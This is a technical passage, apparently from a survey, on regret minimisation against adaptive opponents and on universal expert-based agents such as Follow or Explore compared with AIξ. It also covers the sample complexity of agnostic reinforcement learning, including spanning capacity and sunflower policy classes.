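Dekel and colleagues use a multi-scale random walk to generate the fluctuations in the losses. The fluctuation in round $t$ equals the fluctuation in an earlier round plus a new random step, and the earlier round is $t$ minus the largest power of two that divides $t$. For example, round 180 builds on round 176, which builds on 160, then 128, then 0. Each value contains at most about $\log_2 T$ random steps, so it stays within the allowed range of losses, and each switch gives the agent only about $\log_2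 T$ useful comparisons. With independent noise in each round, the agent could play one action for a long stretch, then another, and compare the averages after a single switch. An ordinary random walk would make distant rounds hard to compare, but it would either drift outside the allowed range or have steps too small to hide $\varepsilon$.

Up to logarithmic factors, the agent needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches to identify the better action. If it makes fewer, it loses about $\varepsilon$ per round for a large share of the $T$ rounds. With $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$, the loss from switching and the loss from playing the worse action are each about $T^{2/3}$.

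An agent that sees the losses of all actions can subtract the common fluctuation, and earlier algorithms guarantee it a regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln k}$ even with switching costs. Without switching costs, an agent that sees only the losses of the actions it takes also achieves order $\sqrt T$ for a fixed number of actions. In this problem, the rate rises to $T^{2/3}$ only when the agent faces both limited feedback and switching costs.

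For switching costs, the exact rate is now known up to a constant factor. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that with $K$ actions the best possible guarantee is of order

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\big(\log(2 + T/K)\big)^{2/3}}$$

as long as this is less than $T$. So playing one action throughout each batch is slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm makes up to four switches at random times within a batch and gives the most weight to losses observed close to a switch, where the fluctuation has had little time to change. The proof covers losses fixed in advance plus switching costs, and does not extend the improvement to every opponent with bounded memory.

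All these results use comparators that repeat an action. Comparators that react to their own rewards are much harder to match. Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (*Chasing Ghosts*, 2014) proved that an agent that sees only its own rewards cannot guarantee regret below order $T/\log^{3/2} T$ against such comparators, even if the environment does not react to the agent.

### Self-interested opponents

Low external regret can rule out low policy regret, as tit-for-tat shows. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that this can happen with opponents who remember any fixed number of past actions, as long as it is at least two. In the example with two remembered actions, the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each round and receives a reward only if its previous two actions were both 1. It then gets 1/2 for playing 1 again and 1 for playing 0.

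Playing 1 forever earns 1/2 per round, the highest average possible. Any sequence with sublinear policy regret must therefore play 1 almost always. But with the past held fixed, playing 0 would have earned 1 in almost every round, so the sequence's external regret is about $T/2$. An agent with sublinear external regret must play 0 almost every time its last two actions were both 1. It then has to play 1 twice before it can earn anything again, so it earns at most about 1/3 per round and has a policy regret of at least about $T/6$.

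The main text of the 2018 paper describes a simpler version that rewards any pair of equal actions. That version does not prove the theorem, because repeating 1, 1, 0, 0 earns 1/2 per round and has neither kind of regret. This section uses the version in the supplement, which does prove it.

An opponent like this is designed only to cause regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that a self-interested opponent who is also learning is more realistic. They call a learning algorithm stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves has little effect on its choice probabilities, and these effects add up to a sublinear total over $T$ rounds. Hedge and EXP3 are stable because their probabilities change by only about $1/\sqrt T$ per round. If both players use stable algorithms with sublinear external regret, both also have sublinear policy regret. For two Hedge players, the bound is of order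 $m\sqrt T$.

The reason is that a slow learner hardly reacts to a few changed moves. But this result uses a weaker kind of policy regret, which replaces only the agent's last $m$ moves and keeps the earlier ones. That makes no difference for an opponent with memory $m$, but Hedge's weights depend on the whole past, so it could have learned something else if the agent had behaved differently from the start.

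For example, suppose the agent chooses Up or Down and the opponent chooses Left or Right. Up earns the agent 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Down earns 1 and 3. The opponent earns 1 for answering Up with Left or Down with Right, and 0 otherwise. If both use Hedge, the agent learns to play Up, the opponent learns to play Left, and the agent earns about 2 per round. If the agent had always played Down, the opponent would have learned to play Right and the agent would have earned about 3 per round. The agent's policy regret measured from the start therefore grows by about 1 per round, but changing only its last few moves would have gained it nothing.

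Policy regret also changes which outcomes count as stable in a game. If every player has sublinear external regret, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains by switching to a fixed action while the others keep playing as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, which accounts for how the other player would respond to the switch. Every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria, such as mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat players, do not correspond to any coarse correlated equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is stable in this case because a player who switched to constant defection would face defection in return.

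*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets the comparators themselves respond to the history and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have linear external regret but sublinear regret by this measure, called repeated policy regret. Liu and colleagues also prove that no agent can keep repeated policy regret sublinear in general unless the comparators change slowly and neither the comparators nor the opponents have perfect recall.

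### Games with states

In many games, a move changes both the situation and the opponent's behaviour. A Markov game models the possible situations as a set of states, and in each state both players' actions determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study $T$ episodes of such a game, each with $H$ steps. In every episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's present and past policies.

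Bounding the opponent's memory is not enough for efficient learning. If the opponent can change its policy arbitrarily from one episode to the next, regret can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the opponent ignores the learner. A fixed reaction rule prevents this, but the learner may still have to try almost every policy, because the opponent may respond in unrelated ways to two policies that differ in a single state. With two actions, five states and five steps, there are $2^{25}$ deterministic policies, or about 34 million.

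Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a consistency condition, which requires that the opponent's behaviour in a given state and step depend only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. The learner can then apply what it has seen of the opponent under one policy to many others, and its policy regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the game. If the opponent's memory is longer than 1, the bound also gets worse when some reachable state is very unlikely to occur, and it is not known whether this is unavoidable. The algorithms have to search through exponentially many policies, so the result limits the data the learner needs but not the computation.

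*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to games in which neither player sees the state directly, and proves a lower bound with the same dependence on $T$. The opponent again follows a fixed rule with bounded memory, and must respond similarly to similar policies. The learner's observations must also reveal enough about the state within a few steps. The algorithm keeps each policy for a long period, but abandons it early if the data contradict the model used to choose it. Because the algorithm rarely changes policy, the opponent's memory adds only a term of order $mH\log T$ to the regret.

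These rates are better than $T^{2/3}$ because the opponent's reaction rule stays the same and the learner can model it. Dekel and colleagues showed that the rate returns to $T^{2/3}$ if the rewards in a Markov decision process may vary arbitrarily over time and the agent sees only the rewards it receives. The better rates also depend on realizability. Nguyen-Tang and Arora assume that the learner has a class of models containing the opponent's possible action probabilities, and Arora's algorithm needs a class that contains the true game and the true reaction rule. Regret is still measured against a class of policies, but the guarantee no longer covers every possible environment.

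### What bounded memory assumes about the world

The mini-batch guarantee holds without a model of the opponent. The losses may change from round to round in any pattern, computable or not. But after the agent has taken a new action for any $m$ rounds, the world must behave as if the agent had always taken it. This condition rules out traps, including irreversible first actions like the one in the impossibility proof, so the agent can test any action fairly at any time.

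The condition applies to the whole interaction, and an opponent with a short memory may fail to meet it. For example, an opponent might remember only the previous round, start by cooperating, and defect whenever either player defected in the round before. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round and then keeps defecting forever, because it always sees its own last defection. Liu and colleagues point out that players can carry information forward through their own actions in this way, so an early move may have effects long after the players have forgotten it.

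Their alternative requires the opponent's memory to fade. Given the last $k$ rounds, anything earlier may change the probability of each of the opponent's moves only by a factor that approaches one exponentially fast as $k$ grows. This excludes the unforgiving opponent. It also excludes exact tit-for-tat, because a single move by the agent changes a probability from zero to one, but it allows a version that occasionally makes the opposite move. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead limits the total size of the opponent's reactions to order $\sqrt T$ and allows unlimited memory. Switching costs can violate that limit even though they depend on only one earlier round.

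Even if the condition holds, $m$ may be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With the best batch length, the bound on average regret depends on the ratio $m/T$. In the earlier example, where the opponent had a memory of 1, the bound took a million rounds to reach 4%. If each round is a day and the opponent remembers a year, it takes a million years.

An agent may also be unable to find out in time whether its opponent forgives defection. Suppose the agent has defected in every round and the opponent has defected in every round but the first. Tit-for-tat and the unforgiving opponent would both have played this way. The agent can learn which one it faces by cooperating for a few rounds, but if the opponent is unforgiving, the agent has already lost the chance of lasting cooperation.

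## A universal agent built from experts

An agent that repeats one action throughout each batch can compete with constant actions, even if the opponent reacts. A harder goal is to compete with every computer program, treating each as an expert with its own way of responding to the history. Poland and Hutter (2005) built an agent with this goal, Follow or Explore (FoE), in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*. AIXI assumes that some program describes the world, whereas FoE aims only to act as well as the best program. Poland and Hutter also had a small version of FoE play against a Bayesian planner.

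### The strategic experts algorithm

The idea of giving experts control for longer and longer periods comes from de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their algorithm has a finite set of experts and works in phases. In phase $i$ it picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. An expert's first phase lasts one round, its second lasts two, and so on. The averages count only what each expert earned while in control, not what it might have earned against moves the opponent made in response to another expert.

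In the long run, the algorithm earns at least as much per round as any expert earned during its own phases, whatever the opponent does. This may be less than the expert would have earned alone. The two match if the opponent is "flexible", meaning that each expert's average reward approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the history, and does so fast enough. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards "always cooperate" and "always defect", so the algorithm learns to cooperate with it.

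Some condition of this kind is necessary, for the same reason that no agent can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. In de Farias and Megiddo's coin-matching game, the agent is guaranteed to win the later rounds only if its first moves matched a secret string.

Exploring with probability $1/i$ is also slow, since it gives only about 14 exploratory phases in the first million. De Farias and Megiddo calculated in a second paper, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, that at this rate the number of phases their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of experts. If the exploration probability is instead $i^{-\alpha}$, for some $\alpha$ between zero and one, the number of phases grows only polynomially.

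### How Follow or Explore works

FoE extends the method to infinitely many experts. Each program on a fixed universal machine is an expert, and a program of $\ell$ bits has prior weight $w = 2^{-\ell}$. Its complexity is $k = \ln(1/w)$, or about 0.69 per bit. The agent makes a series of decisions, $t = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, about which expert to put in charge:

1. An expert becomes active at decision $(1/w)^{16}$. Short programs therefore enter first, and only finitely many are active at any time.
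2. With probability $t^{-1/4}$ the agent explores, which means that it picks an active expert at random in proportion to the prior weights.
3. Otherwise it follows the "perturbed leader", the active expert with the lowest score $\eta_t \hat L + k - q$. Here $\hat L$ is the expert's estimated total loss so far, $\eta_t = t^{-3/4}$ is the learning rate, and $q$ is a fresh random number with mean one.
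4. The chosen expert controls the agent's actions for $t^{1/16}$ rounds, rounded down.
5. If the decision was exploratory, the agent divides the loss from the period by the probability of having explored that expert, and adds the result to the expert's $\hat L$. It leaves the estimates of the other active experts unchanged. After other decisions it updates nothing.

The random number $q$, like the random draw in Hedge, prevents an opponent from predicting the choice. The term $k$ penalizes long programs.

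In step 5, Poland and Hutter use only the feedback on the expert that was in charge, so the agent has to try each program separately. In the usual setting with expert advice, an action's loss counts for every expert that recommended it. That doesn't work in a reactive environment, because the loss also depends on what the agent did in earlier rounds, when a different expert might have done something else.

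Some programs never halt, and no algorithm can detect all of them. If the agent stops each program after, say, $2^t$ steps, FoE becomes fully computable, unlike AIXI. The guarantee then covers only programs that stay within the limit.

### What the guarantee is worth

For losses between 0 and 1, FoE's expected regret against any expert over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^{22} + k\,T^{9/10}$$

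The average regret against every program therefore goes to zero, with no assumption about the environment.

The first term comes from the time before an expert becomes active, when the agent assigns that expert the highest estimated loss that any active expert could receive. Shortly before decision $(1/w)^{16}$, a period lasts about $1/w$ rounds. The agent explores with probability $w^4$, and then picks the least likely active expert with probability about $w$. An estimate can therefore reach $(1/w)^6$, and over $(1/w)^{16}$ decisions the assigned losses add up to $(1/w)^{22}$.

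For a 10-bit program, $1/w$ is 1,024 and the first term is $2^{220}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{66}$. Regret cannot exceed one per round, so the bound is uninformative for at least about that many rounds, even if the unstated constant factor is one. An agent playing a billion rounds per second since the Big Bang would have played about $4 \times 10^{26}$. The program does not become active until decision $2^{160}$, after about $10^{51}$ rounds. The second term is $6.9\,T^{9/10}$, which exceeds the first only after about $5 \times 10^{72}$ rounds.

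Poland and Hutter acknowledge this. They consider a moderately complex task with a good strategy of 500 bits, and say that its weight of $2^{-500}$ is "not distinguishable from zero in all practical situations". With that weight, the first term of the bound has more than 3,300 digits. They conclude that the bound can be relevant at most for small classes of equally weighted experts.

A better analysis could reduce these numbers, but probably not enough to make the universal version practical. If the learner sees only the losses of the expert it follows, its worst-case regret against $n$ equally weighted experts must grow at least like $\sqrt n$, which is about $10^{75}$ when the experts are all strings of 500 bits. Poland (2005), in *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits*, improved the bound for FoE's core, without the growing periods, to order $(1/w)^{11} + k\,T^{3/4}$. For a 10-bit program,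 the first term is still about $10^{33}$. He calls finding better bounds for reactive environments a major open problem.

The growing periods cause a further delay. FoE first puts an expert in charge for two rounds at decision $2^{16}$, or 65,536. In the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat with the losses used earlier, "always defect" beats "always cooperate" over a period of one round, ties over two, and loses over three. Three-round periods begin at decision $3^{16}$, after about 86 million rounds.

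FoE might do better in practice than its worst-case bound, but Poland and Hutter doubt that it usually would. Even after the agent learns that an expert is bad, it keeps exploring at the rate $t^{-1/4}$, which is 10% at decision 10,000 and about 3% at decision one million. They call the design "too defensive" and think it acceptable only if all the experts are fairly good to begin with.

### Experts judged on the actual history

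The guarantee is also limited because it compares FoE with each expert only on the history that actually happened. In each period, an expert's loss is what it would have lost if put in charge at that point, in the situation FoE's earlier choices had produced, rather than what it would have lost if it had been in charge from the first round. After an irreversible mistake, as in Poland and Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, every expert may do equally badly, and FoE then has low regret despite a terrible result.

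The two quantities agree in the long run if a good expert can recover from any situation. Poland and Hutter state a version of this for Markov decision processes, including partially observable ones. If some computable strategy can reach an ideal sequence of states in a fixed number of steps, FoE's average loss approaches the best possible. Recovery takes the same number of rounds each time, so its share of each period approaches zero as the periods lengthen. Tit-for-tat meets the condition because it cooperates again after the agent cooperates for one round.

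This condition is similar to bounded memory and to flexibility. It requires only that the best expert can recover, whereas flexibility constrains how the opponent responds to every expert.

### The contest with a Bayesian planner

The universal versions of both agents need far too much computation to run, so Poland and Hutter gave each agent a small class and let them play five repeated games with two actions per player. Rewards ranged from 0 to 4.

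The Bayesian agent, AIξ, considers all opponents whose next move depends only on both players' last moves, possibly with some randomness. Its prior is uniform over the opponent's transition probabilities, so if the opponent has cooperated in $c$ of the $n$ earlier cases with the same last moves, AIξ gives cooperation a probability of $(c+1)/(n+2)$. It then plans up to eight rounds ahead. To make it explore enough, Poland and Hutter also had it treat any payoff it had not yet seen as possibly far better than any real one.

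FoE had 16 equally weighted experts, one for each rule that picks an action from both players' last moves. Poland and Hutter used a faster variant that also learns from non-exploratory decisions and, at its $t$-th decision, gives an expert control for about $t^{0.24}$ rounds. Games with FoE lasted 20,000 rounds. By the end, it had made about 3,760 decisions and was handing over control for seven rounds at a time. AIξ needed only 100 rounds for most of its other games.

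In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. AIξ soon learns to cooperate with tit-for-tat, and it also learns to cooperate with "two tit-for-tat", which cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. FoE learns to cooperate with "three tit-for-tat", which requires three, but AIξ does not.

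Over eight rounds against three tit-for-tat, constant cooperation earns 15 and constant defection earns 8. AIξ fails despite this difference because it assigns a low probability to the opponent starting to cooperate. According to Poland and Hutter, the planning depth needed to make trying cooperation look worthwhile grows exponentially with the number of cooperative moves required.

FoE doesn't need to predict that the opponent will switch to cooperating, because it regularly tries "always cooperate" anyway. Starting from mutual defection, this expert earns 3 over a four-round period, while "always defect" earns 4. Over five rounds, "always cooperate" earns 6 and "always defect" earns 5. FoE reaches five-round periods after about 2,800 rounds.

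The other games gave similar results against fixed opponents. In the stag hunt, players get 4 each if both cooperate, but defecting earns a safe 2 or 3, so there is less reason to experiment. In chicken, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Players get 2 each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In the battle of the sexes, the players earn something only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. The "stubborn" opponent in the last two games gives way only after the other player has insisted three times in a row.

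| Game and opponent | AIξ | FoE |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, three tit-for-tat | does not learn to cooperate | cooperates |
| Stag hunt, two tit-for-tat | cooperates only if it plans nine rounds ahead | cooperates |
| Stag hunt, three tit-for-tat | does not learn to cooperate | cooperates |
| Chicken, stubborn | gives way | dominates |
| Battle of the sexes, stubborn | gives way | dominates |
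| Matching pennies, alternating | exploits the pattern | exploits the pattern |

In the game of chicken, AIξ cooperates with the stubborn opponent and earns 1 per round. If it defected instead, it would earn nothing for three rounds and 4 in every round after that, so it would be ahead by the fifth round.

When the two agents played each other, the faster learner usually did better. In chicken, FoE played almost at random at first, so AIξ quickly learned to defect. FoE's best reply was then to cooperate, which gave AIξ 4 per round and FoE 1. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to defect often enough early on that AIξ cooperated instead. AIξ always won the battle of the sexes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents tended to end up defecting, and in the stag hunt they learned to cooperate in almost half of the runs. In matching pennies, AIξ had a small early advantage, but the two were even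 in the long run.

The usual result in chicken also shows the problem with judging experts on the actual history. Once AIξ has learned to defect, "always defect" earns FoE nothing over a short period, so FoE has little regret about cooperating. AIξ might well have given way if FoE had defected from the start, but the guarantee doesn't account for this.

The results do not settle the merits of Bayes-optimality, because AIξ planned only eight rounds ahead and its class lacked the stubborn opponent and the two harder versions of tit-for-tat, although it contained random opponents that behave somewhat like them. FoE's class contained good replies to all three missing opponents, since "always cooperate" and "always defect" are among its 16 experts. This is an advantage of working with policies, since a simple policy can be the right response to an opponent that is too complicated for the agent's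 models. FoE's theoretical guarantee explains little of its success. With $n$ equally weighted experts, the bound on average regret is of order $n^2\,T^{-1/10}$, which for 16 experts stays above one until about $10^{24}$ rounds.

Learning quickly helped against another learner, while exploring patiently helped against a stubborn opponent. An agent that does not know which kind it faces cannot choose the right amount of exploration in advance. Poland and Hutter therefore think it "questionable" that any balance between exploration and exploitation is best for all environments.

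### Other agents that choose among programs

Hutter had already proposed a universal agent that selects among programs. In each round, his "best vote" method runs every program up to a given length and time limit, and each program outputs an action and a rating, which estimates the program's own value. The agent takes the action of the highest-rated program among those for which it has found a proof that the program's ratings are never too high. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* states that this agent's rating is at least as high as that of any program with such a proof. The ratings estimate value under AIXI's mixture, so the result relates to actual reward only as far as the mixture does.

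Later work on infinite classes of experts obtained much better bounds for environments that do not react. Meng, Sarkar and Dahleh (2021), in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Infinitely Many Experts*, put the experts in a list and gradually consult more of them. With $K$ actions, the algorithm's regret against the expert in position $i$ is of order $iK + \sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the list contains all binary strings in order of length, a 10-bit program is at position 2,046 or earlier, so with two actions the first term is at most about 4,000, instead of $10^{66}$.

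They also note that an existing algorithm, Exp4, could achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT \ln i}$ if it could consult infinitely many experts in every round. For a 500-bit program, two actions and a million rounds, this is about 26,000, or less than 3% of the number of rounds. Long programs are therefore mainly a computational problem in a non-reactive environment. In a reactive one, the agent also lacks information, because it learns about only one expert from each trial.

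*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) also considers agents that learn only from the rewards they receive, but it does not use regret to judge them. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must not overestimate its own rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must also keep testing it, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall ever further short of the promises.

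An auction among hypotheses can produce a universal agent. Each hypothesis has some money and bids for control of the next decision. The winner pays the reward it promised and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to regret because low regret can require low reward. Suppose that in every round a safe option gives a reward of 1/2, and another option gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 rounds, a deterministic agent that always takes the safe option gets 500, the most it can get. But its regret is also 500, because the other option would have given 1 every time. If it takes the safe option in only half of the rounds, its reward and its regret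 both fall to 250. The agents that Oesterheld and colleagues propose learn to take the safe option almost always. Two of them can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but the theory does not guarantee it. They aim only for the current round's reward, and the theory does not establish how quickly they learn.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI, an agent that predicts its own total reward over a fixed number of coming rounds, without a model of the environment or a list of expert policies. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except in a small, constant share of rounds, when it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, for suitable settings, its future value eventually stays within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. As with FoE, the optimum is the best that any policy could still achieve after the agent's own history. But the proof requires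 the class of predictors to contain the true distribution of the agent's rewards, which depends on both the environment and the agent. This is a realizability assumption, which FoE's much weaker guarantee does not need.

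## Finding the best policy in a class by reinforcement learning

Follow or Explore tests its experts one at a time and judges each in whatever situation the earlier experts left behind. Neither is necessary if the environment restarts repeatedly under the same rules, because every policy then starts from the same point and old data can help evaluate policies the agent has never run. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes such restarts, although an agent with only one life doesn't have them. Under this assumption, learning theorists have worked out how many episodes the agnostic goal requires. The number often grows exponentially with episode length.

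### Markov decision processes and the agnostic goal

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode has a horizon of $H$ steps. At each step the agent sees the state, chooses one of $A$ actions and receives a reward. The rewards of an episode add up to at most 1. The agent does not know the probabilities, but they are the same in every episode. A policy $\pi$ now assigns an action to each state, and its value $V^\pi$ is its expected total reward per episode.

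The agent also has a class $\Pi$ of policies, such as all those that a neural network of a certain size can represent. After some number of episodes it must output a policy $\hat\pi$ that satisfies

$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\geq\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^\pi - \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. No policy in $\Pi$ has to be optimal, or even good. Agnostic classification is the special case $H = 1$, where the state is the input, the action is the predicted label, and a correct label earns a reward of 1.

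The Markov condition excludes very little by itself. If each state includes everything that has happened so far in the episode, any environment that restarts under the same rules is a Markov decision process. But there may then be so many states that the agent never sees the same one twice and cannot learn what to do in each state separately.

Most guarantees for such large processes assume that the agent has a class of candidate value functions, one of which gives the true optimal value of every action in every state. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations*, object that the optimal value function is often too complicated for this assumption to hold. For example, a person can leave many mazes by keeping one hand on the wall, but the expected time to the exit from each point depends on the whole layout. A class of value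 functions yields a class of policies, because the agent can choose the action with the highest value under each function. Deriving a value function from a policy, however, requires knowledge of the environment. An agent that starts from a class of policies therefore assumes less than one that starts from a class of value functions or models.

### Evaluating many policies with the same data

The most direct method is to run each policy about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times and keep the one with the highest average reward. This is practical for a hundred policies but not for all the policies a neural network can represent.

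The agent can instead choose all its actions at random and use each episode to evaluate every policy that would have taken the same actions. If $R_i$ is the total reward in episode $i$, the estimate for $\pi$ after $n$ episodes is

$$\hat V^\pi = \frac{A^H}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\pi \text{ agrees with every action in episode } i]$$

Random actions agree with $\pi$ throughout an episode with probability $A^{-H}$, so multiplying by $A^H$ makes the estimate correct on average. The method needs on the order of $A^H \ln|\Pi| / \varepsilon^2$ episodes. As with Hedge, this number grows only logarithmically with the size of the class, but it grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million ($2^{20}$) is informative about any given policy. For a class of $10^{12}$ policies and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, reweighting takes about 3 billion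 episodes, ignoring constants, while running each policy separately takes at least $10^{14}$.

In the worst case, not much can be done about this. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 result that for some policy classes every method needs on the order of $\min\{A^H, |\Pi|, SA\}/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states. A binary tree with a million branches at the end, only one of which leads to a reward, illustrates the difficulty.

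Some environments are easier. Dann and colleagues assume that the matrix of transition probabilities has a low rank $d$ under every policy in the class. This holds, for instance, if the many observable states are all noisy pictures of $d$ hidden situations. A policy's expected reward at each step is then a fixed linear combination of its expected rewards at the previous $d$ steps. The agent uses reweighting for only the first $3d$ steps and extrapolates the rest. The cost is of order

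$$\left(\frac{H}{d}\right)^{4d} \frac{A^{3d}\,\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a smaller logarithmic term. For rank 2, two actions and 100 steps, the factor in front of $\ln|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ is about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$, compared with $10^{30}$ for plain reweighting. For 20 steps, however, it is about 6 billion, which is worse than the million for plain reweighting. Dann and colleagues also proved that some exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable.

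If the agent has a simulator, which returns a random next state and reward for any state and action, it can use trajectory trees. Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced this method around 1999. The agent builds each tree as follows:

1. Draw a starting state.
2. Query the simulator once for each action in that state, which gives $A$ next states.
3. Do the same for each new state until the tree has $H$ levels.

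A finished tree fixes the outcome of every chance event, so each policy follows a single path through it and collects a definite reward. A policy's average reward over many independent trees approaches its value. A tree therefore works like a labelled example in classification, because every policy in the class can be scored on it. As many trees are needed as examples, so about 8,480 are again enough for 1,000 policies and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, however long the horizon. But the number of queries needed to build each tree still grows exponentially with the horizon, and a full tree with two actions and 20 steps requires about 2.1 million.

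### Spanning capacity

Much of a full tree may be useless, because no policy in the class would ever take most of its branches. Jia and colleagues measure how large the useful part can be. Take any deterministic Markov decision process $M$, in which each action leads to a fixed next state. Every policy follows one path through it. The spanning capacity is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies can reach at any one step:

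$$C_{\text{span}}(\Pi) = \max_{M}\, \max_{h \leq H}\, \big|\{(s,a) : \text{some } \pi \in \Pi \text{ reaches } (s,a) \text{ at step } h \text{ of } M\}\big|$$

It depends only on the class and not on the actual environment. It is never larger than $A^H$, $|\Pi|$ or $SA$.

A simple class with a small capacity has two actions, 0 and 1, and one policy for each state, which plays 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of states and so billions of policies. But in a deterministic process, a policy can leave the all-zero path only once, at one of the $H$ states along it, and it plays 0 from then on. At step 20, the policies can therefore reach at most 21 state-action pairs. In a tree of 20 steps, they can reach at most 230 of the 2.1 million branches. If each policy may play 1 in up to $\ell$ states, the capacity is of order $H^\ell$.

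Suppose the class contains every policy that plays a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the state. In a process shaped like a binary tree, each sequence ends at a different state-action pair, so the capacity is $2^H$. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) report in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the capacity is also exponential for linear policies, which choose actions using a weighted sum of the state's features. This limits the concept's practical value, because linear policies are among the simplest in common use.

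For an agent with a simulator, the spanning capacity settles the question of cost almost completely. Jia and colleagues proved that the number of samples needed is at most of order

$$\frac{H\, C_{\text{span}}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

and at least of order $C_{\text{span}}(\Pi)\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The upper bound comes from building only the useful part of each tree. For the lower bound, take the deterministic process that has the most reachable pairs and hide a slightly better reward at one of them. Each run visits only one pair at that step, so the agent has to search through them all. The lower bound concerns the worst environment, and a particular environment may be much easier.

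### Learning without a simulator

Without a simulator, the agent has to start each episode from the beginning. This makes little difference if the transitions are deterministic, because the agent can return to any state by repeating its earlier actions. If the transitions are random, a small spanning capacity is no longer enough.

In the proof, each episode presents the agent with one of $2^{2H}$ combination locks, chosen at random. In about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them, playing the best policy's action at every step earns a reward with probability 3/4, and any mistake reduces this to 1/2. In the other locks the probability is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The agent cannot tell from the states whether it has made a mistake, or whether its actions affect the reward at all. With $H = 20$ steps there are about a trillion locks, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice and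 cannot try a second combination on it. A simulator would let it retry the same lock as often as it liked.

Jia and colleagues proved that for every $\ell \geq 2$ there is a class whose capacity is at most of order $H^{4\ell+2}$ but for which an online agent needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^\ell$ or $2^{H/3}$ episodes, whichever is smaller. Therefore, no fixed polynomial in the capacity, $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$ can bound the number of episodes needed for every class.

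They found an additional condition that makes online learning possible. A class is a $(K, D)$-sunflower if there is a core of at most $K$ policies and each policy in the class has a set of at most $D$ special states, chosen so that the following holds. On any stretch of an episode with no special states after the first step of the stretch, the policy behaves like some core policy. In the class where each policy plays 1 in a single state, the core consists of the all-zero policy and, for each step, a policy that plays 1 in every state at that step and 0 at all other steps. This gives $K = H+1$ and $D = 1$.

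An improved version of reweighting works for this class. The agent picks a core policy at random in each episode instead of picking each action at random. Whatever states come up, at least one of the 21 core policies takes the same actions as the policy under evaluation, so the weights never exceed 21.

An algorithm called POPLER handles sunflowers in general. It first looks for the special states that the agent can reach with a noticeable probability, and ignores the others at a small cost in accuracy. It then estimates each policy's value in pieces, using reweighted data from the core policies to work out how the policy moves from one special state to the next. The number of episodes is at most of order

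$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H D^6\, C_{\text{span}}(\Pi)}{\varepsilon^4}\right) K^2 \ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the horizon, but not small. For the single-state class with 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 1.9 billion, while plain reweighting needs only about 100 million. With 40 steps, POPLER's factor is about 28 billion and plain reweighting's is $10^{14}$.

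The sunflower condition is not enough by itself either. Suppose a class has one policy for each path through a binary tree, and each policy follows its path and plays 0 in all other states. The all-zero policy can be the whole core, with the $H$ states on each path as the special states for that path's policy. But the capacity is $2^H$, so an agent still has to search through all the paths.

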